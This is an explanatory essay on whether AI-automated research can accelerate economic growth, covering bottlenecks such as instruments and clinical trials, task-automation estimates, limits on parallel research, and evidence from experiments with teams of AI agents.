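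Data can limit AI research in a similar way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists both data and compute for experiments as possible limits on the pace of software progress. Income can pay for more data and compute, as in Cunningham and colleagues' model, but this loop through the wider economy is slower.

### Instruments, patients and time

Outside AI, many experiments need something other than compute. Materials researchers, for example, may use a synchrotron, a large ring-shaped machine that produces intense X-rays. Faster analysis does not add hours at the machine. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Helmers and Overman (2017), who found that scientists near Britain's Diamond Light Source published more after it opened, relative to scientists elsewhere in the country. Better access to the instrument let the same people do more research.

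Physics and materials science departments in the United States spend about 15 percent of their research budgets on equipment. In a hypothetical field, instruments have this same weight and computers do all the other work. Research compute grows by 20 percent a year and instrument capacity by 3 percent. The table shows research input relative to its starting level.

| Years | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
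|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 33 | 10 |
| 40 | 1,075 | 22 |

If β = 3, technology in this field eventually grows by 5.8 percent a year with an elasticity of one. With an elasticity of 0.5, growth eventually slows to 1 percent a year, a third of the growth rate of instrument capacity. But after ten years, the two cases are still hard to tell apart. Rapid early progress in an automated laboratory would therefore be weak evidence that instruments will not become a bottleneck.

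An economy can at least manufacture more instruments. If computers and the machines they control could build synchrotrons, as Restrepo's model allows, instrument capacity could grow as fast as output and would no longer be a ceiling.

Patients are harder to supply, because the number who can take part in medical trials grows only with the population or with the fraction who volunteer. Trials also take time, and enrolling twice as many patients does not make a six-year trial end in three. If finding a promising drug takes four years and testing it takes six, instant discovery shortens the process from ten years to six, which makes it only 1.7 times as fast. Companies could test more drugs at once, but a project that builds on the result of an earlier trial would still have to wait for it. Restrepo's model leaves out this kind of delay because its tasks have no duration, and twice as much compute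 always does twice as much of a task.

AI could reduce the need for trials by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, or by finding early signs that predict a patient's long-term health. In the model, each advance would replace a slow way of doing a task with a faster one. But confirming that the early signs are reliable still requires following patients for years.

### How fast people's share of tasks has shrunk

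So far the division of tasks between people and machines has been fixed. In practice, machines keep taking over more of them. Let h be the fraction of tasks that only people can do. If compute is so abundant that the human tasks alone limit research, and people divide their time evenly among them, research input is

R = N × (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

A smaller h helps in two ways, because fewer tasks hold back the rest and the same people can concentrate on them. If h shrinks at a constant rate k, technology grows in the long run at

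g_Z = (n + k/(1 − σ)) / β

With σ = 0.3 and k = 2 percent a year, this is 1.3 percent. Faster growth requires faster automation, and more compute alone does not help.

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure k for the US economy. No statistical agency records which tasks people do and which machines do, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool in what they call a "heroic measurement". For each sector, they asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do. They then asked what fraction of each task machines had taken over at different dates, and averaged the answers.

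In private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. The share left to people therefore shrank by about 1.7 percent a year. In computer manufacturing it shrank by about 4.2 percent a year, and in retail by 1.6 percent.

Combining these rates with official productivity figures, they estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Most growth came from using these machines for more tasks. If firms had kept improving their machines but used them only for tasks already automated by 1950, productivity growth since then would have been at least 87 percent lower.

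These figures depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation was only half as high, machines' 3.6-point lead drops to 0.1 points. The results also vary with σ. The lost growth falls to 57 percent when σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent when σ is 0.5. The higher figure would mean that productivity would have declined without further automation. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the measurement many times to check its consistency, and they warn in the March 2026 draft that the numbers may change.

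### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then use these estimates to simulate the future. In their model, research uses the economy's general output as its input, so machines take over research tasks at the same pace as goods production. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They set β at 3 and σ at 0.3.

In the first simulation, machines throughout the economy continue to improve as they have in private business since 1950. Annual growth rises only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

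In the second scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some of the tasks.

The difference comes from the strength of the feedback loop, which Jones and Tonetti summarise in a number Φ. Each 1 percent rise in total output eventually leads to a further Φ percent rise in output per person through research and automation. Φ is 0.95 in the first simulation and 2.06 in the second, and growth explodes when it is above 1. Below 1, the long-run growth of income per person is

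Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

In the first simulation this rate is 19 percent a year, although the economy takes centuries to approach it. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9 percent, and a Φ just above 1 would make growth explosive. The simulation is therefore much more informative about this century than about the distant future.

Jones and Tonetti also compare three versions of what happens to the last tasks: machines eventually do everything, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, or people's share approaches zero without reaching it. For the historical path, all three look the same for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines do everything, but falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve, if people always keep some tasks.

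Newer results raise growth in the fast scenario but barely change the slow one. In slides from May 2026, Jones calls the fast scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere", and its growth rate reaches 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique published in July, says growth reaches that rate in 2040 and gives the newer version's elasticity as 0.2. A lower elasticity on its own would slow growth, so other parameters must have changed too.

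In both scenarios, the model uses a single automation process for research and production, so it cannot represent an economy in which computers take over research decades before they take over nursing or electrical work. AI companies are trying to bring about this order.

### Could automation outrun the bottlenecks?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to how seriously they take weak links. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

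The formula for a shrinking human share gives a rough idea of how fast that share would have to fall. For research input to grow by 20 percent a year with σ = 0.3 and n = 1 percent, people's share of research tasks would have to shrink by 13.3 percent a year, halving about every five years. It would halve every 40 years at the historical rate for private business and every 17 years at the computer industry's rate. With Tadepalli's central elasticity of 0.61, a decline of 7.4 percent a year would be enough. This is still nearly twice the computer industry's rate, so Restrepo's growth rates require a clear break with the past if people still do part of the research.

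*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a reason to expect automation to reach the last tasks. In its model, machines become more productive at a task as data about it accumulate. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the economy has to expand all of them, so capital and data spread across all of them and automation keeps advancing. If tasks are close substitutes, capital may concentrate in the few where data are already plentiful, and automation may not spread to the rest. A low elasticity of substitution between tasks therefore slows growth at any given level of automation but makes full automation more likely.

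Another objection is that the list of tasks is fixed, though research in 2060 may not consist of the same steps as research today, and a new method can make an old bottleneck irrelevant. Jones and Tonetti reply that their model allows for new ways of doing an old task. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Similarly, a program that predicts a protein's structure is a new way of finding that structure. Jones and Tonetti add that in a model of weak links, inventing additional tasks could easily lower output, because each one is another possible point of failure.

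This is a stronger defense of the theory than of the measurement. ChatGPT was asked to list tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today, so the list leaves out work that people have taken on since, such as repairing computers. If much of this new work is essential, people's share of tasks has shrunk more slowly than estimated. The list also leaves out tasks that new methods eliminated, which biases the estimates in the opposite direction.

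Bayesian Investor objects mainly to the assumed pace of automation. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI systems that learn general skills could affect them much. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because robots should be able to do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030. After that, energy and other physical inputs, rather than human labor, would limit growth, and the elasticity between human and automated tasks would no longer matter.

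The main evidence for this date is that the length of tasks AI models can complete is increasing rapidly. Those measurements mostly cover software and other computer work, and extending them to laboratories and building sites is a further assumption. Bayesian Investor argues that robots already have learning abilities comparable to people's and mainly lack training data, compute and ordinary hardware engineering. Bayesian Investor interprets the slow scenario in Jones's work as implying that machines will not match people at general physical work until the 2040s or later, and attributes nearly all of the disagreement about growth to this difference in dates.

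## Whether more compute yields proportionally more science

Even if computers could do every research task, twice as much research compute might not double the pace of discovery. Two teams working at the same time may find the same thing, and some steps cannot start until others finish. Restrepo's equation leaves this out by making the growth of technology proportional to research input. The parallel-research exponent p allows for it:

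g_Z = Z^(−β) × R^p

With p = 1, the equation is the same as Restrepo's. With p = 0.5, doubling research input at a given level of technology speeds up discovery by only 41 percent, and doubling the pace of discovery takes four times the input.

### What the exponent changes

Technology grows at a constant rate when Z^β grows as fast as R^p. Once computers do nearly all research, R grows as fast as compute, so

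g_Z = p × g_Q / β

g_Y = g_Q × (1 + p/β)

A lower p also reduces the compute that science should get. Long-run output is now proportional to λ^(p/β) × (1 − λ), which is largest at

λ = p / (p + β)

With β = 3, lowering p from 1 to 0.5 halves the growth of technology and lowers this ceiling on the science share from 25 to 14 percent.

Past growth reveals little about p because steady growth identifies only the ratio p/β. If research input grows by 6 percent a year and technology by 2 percent, that ratio is one third, so p could be 1 and β 3, or p could be 0.5 and β 1.5. Both pairs give the same long-run growth and the same ceiling on the science share.

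The two pairs differ in how quickly technology growth reaches its long-run rate, because the growth rate of g_Z is now p × g_Q − β × g_Z. If compute grows by 20 percent a year and technology growth starts at 1 percent, its long-run rate is 6.7 percent with either pair. After ten years it reaches 3.8 percent with the first pair but only 2.2 percent with the second.

p therefore has a separate effect on long-run growth only if machine research parallelises differently from human research. The table starts from p = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which together fit the US record. It assumes that compute grows by 20 percent a year and that β stays the same when machines take over research, since β describes the ideas that remain.

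| p for machine research | Growth of technology | Growth of output | Ceiling on science share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 21.7% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 3.3% | 23.3% | 14% |
| 0.75 (same as people) | 6.3% | 26.3% | 24% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 28.3% | 29% |

Output grows by more than 20 percent in every row because most of the growth comes from production compute. Technology is much more sensitive to p than output is.

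The software feedback loop is even more sensitive to how well research parallelises. Tadepalli includes the same kind of exponent in the model of AI research, where progress accelerates only if the return to efficiency is above 1. The central estimate of this return, 1.07, is based on the growth of human staff. If copies of an AI system parallelised half as well as people do, the return would be about 0.54 and progress would not accelerate.

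In principle, p could exceed 1 if researchers made one another more productive. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training groups of AI agents, cites the finding that patents rise with city size to the power of about 1.15, so a city twice as large produces about 2.2 times as many. But inventive people move to large cities, so this comparison does not show what would happen if the whole world did twice as much research.

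### Why research may be hard to divide

Any constant p above zero still implies that enough compute could make technology advance arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible. Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots and wants to make them more cheaply. However many engineers join the team, the factory's productivity will not double within ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds.

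A company can double production by doing the same thing twice, but a second copy of a blueprint adds almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can split the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

In AI research, Trammell identifies two obstacles:

- **Serial depth.** Training a model consists partly of computations that need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each experiment. If a project needs ten rounds of experiments and each takes a day, it takes ten days on any number of machines.
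- **Coordination.** A million AI researchers are useful only if they can find different things to do, learn from one another's results and put the pieces together.

Trying every possible model at once would not get around this. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. A device that stored them all with today's technology would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

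Agents duplicate more of each other's work as the team grows. For example, suppose a problem has 100 directions worth exploring, and each agent picks one at random.

| Agents | Different directions explored |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 63.4 |
| 200 | 86.6 |
| 400 | 98.2 |

With ten agents, almost no work is repeated. Going from 200 agents to 400 adds fewer than 12 new directions. A coordinator could give each of the first 100 agents a different direction, but the 101st would have nothing new to do. In this example p is close to 1 for a small team and falls towards zero as the team grows, so an estimate of p from small teams would be much too high for large ones.

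Trammell therefore adds a separate input called "parallelization technology", meaning everything that helps people or machines divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. A simulator that let engineers test many factory changes at once would count. So would Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. If K is the amount of research effort that current methods can absorb, the equation becomes

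g_Z = Z^(−β) × (the smaller of R and K)

When R is below K, more research effort speeds up discovery as before. When R is above K, more effort makes no difference until someone finds a way to raise K. Raising K is itself a research problem, subject to the same limits.

Trammell thinks that K has usually grown fast enough for the supply of researchers to be the main limit. If so, historical growth rates contain little information about K, even though K could become decisive once AI greatly increases the number of researchers.

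Trammell distinguishes three cases for an AI system that improves its own algorithms:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as research effort grows. The usual models then give the right answer.
2. It improves faster than the algorithms do but more slowly than research effort grows. Progress still explodes, but later.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate once, without making it keep rising.

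The following numerical example of these cases assumes that β = 1, roughly the estimate for AI software, and that each 1 percent improvement in algorithms increases research effort by 1.5 percent. Algorithms initially improve at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year, and K initially equals R.

| Rise in K for each 1% improvement in algorithms | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.5% or more | Progress becomes infinite after 2 years |
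| 1.2% | Progress becomes infinite after 5 years |
| 1% | Growth stays at 100% a year |
| 0.5% | Growth slows to 17% a year after ten years |

The same limit could apply to Restrepo's long-run path. With β = 3, research compute grows three times as fast as technology, so K would have to rise by 3 percent for every 1 percent improvement in technology. If K rose by only 2 percent, technology growth would fall from 6.7 percent a year to 4.0 percent after ten years and 2.9 percent after twenty, and adding compute to research would not prevent the decline. A low p would be less damaging, since growth would settle at a lower rate instead of continuing to fall.

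Machines may still be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to raise K a great deal, but only once.

Automation could also speed up research without increasing the number of researchers. AI systems may become better researchers faster than people can, and they won't leave to found a competitor. But copies of today's models tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers might eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human ones, though.

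The argument shows that K is finite at any moment, but not that it is low enough to matter. Doubling a factory's productivity in ten minutes is an extreme case, and a research programme lasting years has time for many rounds of experiments. We also do not know how fast K rises as technology improves.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Trammell proposes to measure this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. The experimenters would look for the team size at which additional agents mostly repeat others' work or get in their way, and then test how far better coordination tools raise that size. Every group would have the same amount of time, because a longer project also runs into harder ideas, and the result would then mix p with β.

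*Avalon-M1* cites Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Opus 5.5 model, which describes a test close to this design, in which teams of one to a hundred agents worked on tasks for 24 hours. Scores rose with team size, but with diminishing returns. *Avalon-M1* also cites an experiment by Qian and colleagues with more than a thousand agents, in which performance followed a logistic curve, rising and then levelling off. A limit like K would produce that curve, but scores can also level off because a test has a maximum.

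*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compares four agents working in parallel with a single agent on four fixed problems. On an optimisation problem from a programming contest, four agents raised the average best score by 21 percent. On the problem closest to real AI research, improving the training of a small language model, they brought no gain. Progress also slowed, and in the second half of their budget the agents improved the contest score by only another 1.2 percent.

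Contest scores aren't proportional to knowledge. A 1 percent better score may take a trivial change early in the search but a major insight near the best possible solution. If scores were proportional to knowledge, a 21 percent gain from four times as many agents would imply a p of about 0.14, so this number is only illustrative.

Letting agents talk to one another helped on some problems but did not stop the slowdown. On one problem, a communicating team led the separate agents by 13 percent for the same spending, but on the contest problem it was slightly behind. Having agents discard their session history and start afresh helped more. On one problem, a team that did this finished 15 percent ahead of the separate agents.

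Agents can still duplicate work when they share what they know. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents worked on a library for reading XML files and shared notes and results. The notes recorded finished work but did not reliably show what each agent was about to do. Two agents independently chose the same next step. One then posted a note claiming that area of work, but the other could learn of the claim only by rereading the right note. Within 13 minutes, the pair had built two features twice, and the second versions did not improve the best score.

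Better organisation reduces such waste. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents with specialised roles and shared experience wrote programs for graphics chips that ran in 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time than those of agents working independently. They also beat agents that shared experience but had no specialised roles, by 1.3 to 33.9 percent. These gains suggest that people can raise K by organising agents better, at least for small teams.

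Team size has similar effects in software development, which resembles research less closely. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that as a team grows, each agent first becomes more efficient, perhaps because agents can specialise, and then less efficient as coordination takes more effort. A single constant p cannot describe both phases. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents but scored significantly better in only one of the four combinations of model and reasoning effort tested.

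Some experiments vary the amount of search instead of the number of agents. *ScientistOne* (2026), which describes an automated research system, varies how many versions of a solution the system may evaluate at each step. Allowing 200 versions improved the result on one task by 20 percent. Allowing 500 improved it no further, and none of the other tasks benefited from allowing more versions. Exploring more independent approaches helped more on tasks that had many different kinds of solution. This evidence is weak because the system ran only once at each setting.

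More search can also produce more false successes. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) studies AI systems that propose formulas to fit data, and warns that stronger search can produce formulas that fit the data used in the search but not new data. Measuring progress by the same score the search optimises can therefore overstate the benefit of compute.

Some results on the NanoGPT problem that Trammell suggests are already public. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI coding agents spent two weeks trying to reduce the number of training steps needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They did about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 hours of chip time. The best result was 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human record of 2,990.

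A later comparison on the same problem, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, covers 153 runs by 18 models. Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 3,010 steps in the first 24 hours and to 2,726 over 8.7 days. It improved on the human record by much more than the earlier agents did, so model quality seems to matter a great deal. But neither project varied only the number of agents working at once, so the results show what longer runs and better models can achieve and are little help in estimating p.

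### Results per hour of experimental compute

A better researcher needs fewer experiments to reach the same result. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability, which they call experimental research taste, on eight AI research tasks, including selecting training data, training language models and defending models against adversarial prompts. The AI model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but the same second model always wrote and ran the code, so the tested model's programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one H100 chip and 120 hours overall.

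Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two experts per task. They used the best attempt on each task as the human standard. If a model matches in 20 chip hours what the best expert achieved in 40, its compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differ so much between tasks. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282, while an attempt by an expert cost $9,123.

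The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can hold if extra compute adds little to the score near the end of an attempt, because a slightly better result then takes many more hours of compute. If all the results lay on one curve, the recent trends would imply that doubling the compute raises the score, measured from a weak starting solution, by only about 15 percent. This calculation is rough because models differ in how they use their time, but it suggests strongly diminishing returns to longer experiments on a fixed problem.

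The compute multiplier does not estimate p. Each attempt ran one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip. Jaffe and Sherburn stress that adding a second chip would not be equivalent to doubling the time. A longer attempt allows more rounds of learning, whereas more chips only allow more experiments in each round. Better taste therefore eases Trammell's problem of serial depth by reducing the number of rounds needed, but the multiplier does not measure how many agents can usefully work together.

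More thinking between experiments may also help. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep reasoning while an experiment ran. This raised its compute efficiency by a factor of 1.38 and its total cost by 53 percent. But the interval for the efficiency factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect.

The tasks were easier than real AI research in one important way, because the models could check their progress against a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Models also judged the reliability of results less well than the best experts. Those experts measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment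 to check its result.

None of the 540 classified solutions by AI models contained a newly invented component. Most tuned or combined existing methods. The experts' solutions contained no inventions either, so this result may not mean that the models are weak at invention. Combining known methods may be the best strategy with 40 hours on one chip.

### How much research AI systems do now

Mathematics suits large teams of agents because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. An internal AI system produced the proof, and OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

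OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours, according to TechSpot (2026). If all the agents worked the whole time, they did about as much work as one agent running continuously for a century. OpenAI's researchers still made important decisions. According to *Avalon-M1*, they chose which version of the problem each group of agents worked on, moved agents between problems and passed insights between groups. They never tried using a single agent for comparison, so nobody knows how much using so many helped.

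In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This long-standing conjecture held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, grows exponentially with the problem's size. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that a Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In December, Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

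People therefore directed the work in some of these projects and left the central step entirely to AI in others. The projects are all successes on famous problems, and the number of failed attempts is unknown. They show that AI can do mathematical research of the highest difficulty, but not how the number of discoveries rises with compute.

AI companies now use AI for much of their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate was based on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

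AI could lead a quarter of the work without speeding up the whole by much. Suppose this 26 percent also accounted for 26 percent of research costs, and AI made it free. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, and the people doing the rest worked as before, research input would rise at most 1.6-fold. The gain could be larger if people moved to the remaining tasks or used AI to do them faster.

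In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the model was "far from substituting for" the company's research scientists and engineers. It also reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. METR (2026) tested the model before release to see whether it would dramatically accelerate AI research at the company, and Anthropic described the external test results as consistent with its own conclusion.

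METR's later report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. This does not necessarily contradict the September statement, because METR measured how fast the models improved, which has other causes too, while Anthropic had asked whether AI by itself had doubled the pace. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate, because Anthropic required METR to redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

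### More papers do not mean more knowledge

The number of scientific papers is rising much faster than any plausible measure of knowledge. Monthly submissions to arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals publish them, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), the site announced that it would limit each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap response to AI. Its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

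*Times Higher Education* reported that submissions still rose in October, to 42,152. The limit of two papers a month affects only people who would otherwise submit more, so they probably account for little of the growth unless they passed papers to co-authors. More people may be submitting, or each may be submitting slightly more often.

Doubling in two years means growing about 41 percent a year. If each paper contained the same amount of knowledge, science would seem to have accelerated enormously. But if AI mainly makes papers easier to write, research input and knowledge may have changed very little, and counting papers would greatly overstate p.

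Individual researchers can also benefit more than science as a whole. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, summarises Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers and received 4.8 times as many citations. But the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent, and follow-on engagement among researchers fell by 22 percent.

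Productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, so AI may not have caused the threefold difference. The narrower range of topics fits Trammell's concern about researchers crowding into the same directions. If AI is causing such crowding, it could raise each scientist's output while lowering p for science as a whole.

### Which results could raise output

In the growth model, a discovery raises Z only if it makes production work more valuable. A proof about the equations of fluid motion may eventually help engineers, but it does not by itself improve an aircraft or a power station. An algorithm that is faster on extremely large problems may not be faster on the problems companies solve today.

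Faster programs for graphics chips have a more direct effect, because they let the same chips do more work. METR's estimate and the *TasteVal* results measure progress within AI research, which mainly lowers α. They do not show how quickly AI will improve technology in the rest of the economy.

Laboratory sciences come closer to Z, and AI has produced useful results there. Tomašev and colleagues mention halicin, a new antibiotic compound that a team at MIT identified with AI, and AI-designed viruses that could help fight resistant bacteria. AI systems have also proposed 2.2 million new crystal structures, according to Oettl. But most of these are candidates, and a new material does not raise output until people have made it, tested it and found a use for it.

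Oettl divides research into choosing a question, generating ideas, designing a candidate and testing it. The productivities of the four stages multiply. Taken literally, this means making design a hundred times more productive would do the same for research as a whole. But Oettl's own account of drug development points to a smaller gain, because clinical trials have become the main constraint.

How much a field gains from compute depends partly on whether it can expand testing along with computation. *From Search to Research* (2026) reports tests of automated search in quantitative finance and predicts that the benefits will carry over to problems with informative feedback, work that can improve step by step, and an independent final test. Code and repeatable data analysis often meet these conditions. Research that depends on slow feedback or expensive physical experiments may respond differently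 to compute.

Drug development shows why progress in the computational stage alone is a poor measure of overall progress. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug has doubled about every nine years, even though computational design and automated screening improved. In contrast, the cost of genome sequencing fell by several orders of magnitude. The sequencing machines themselves improved, so biologists could collect far more data as well as analyse it faster.
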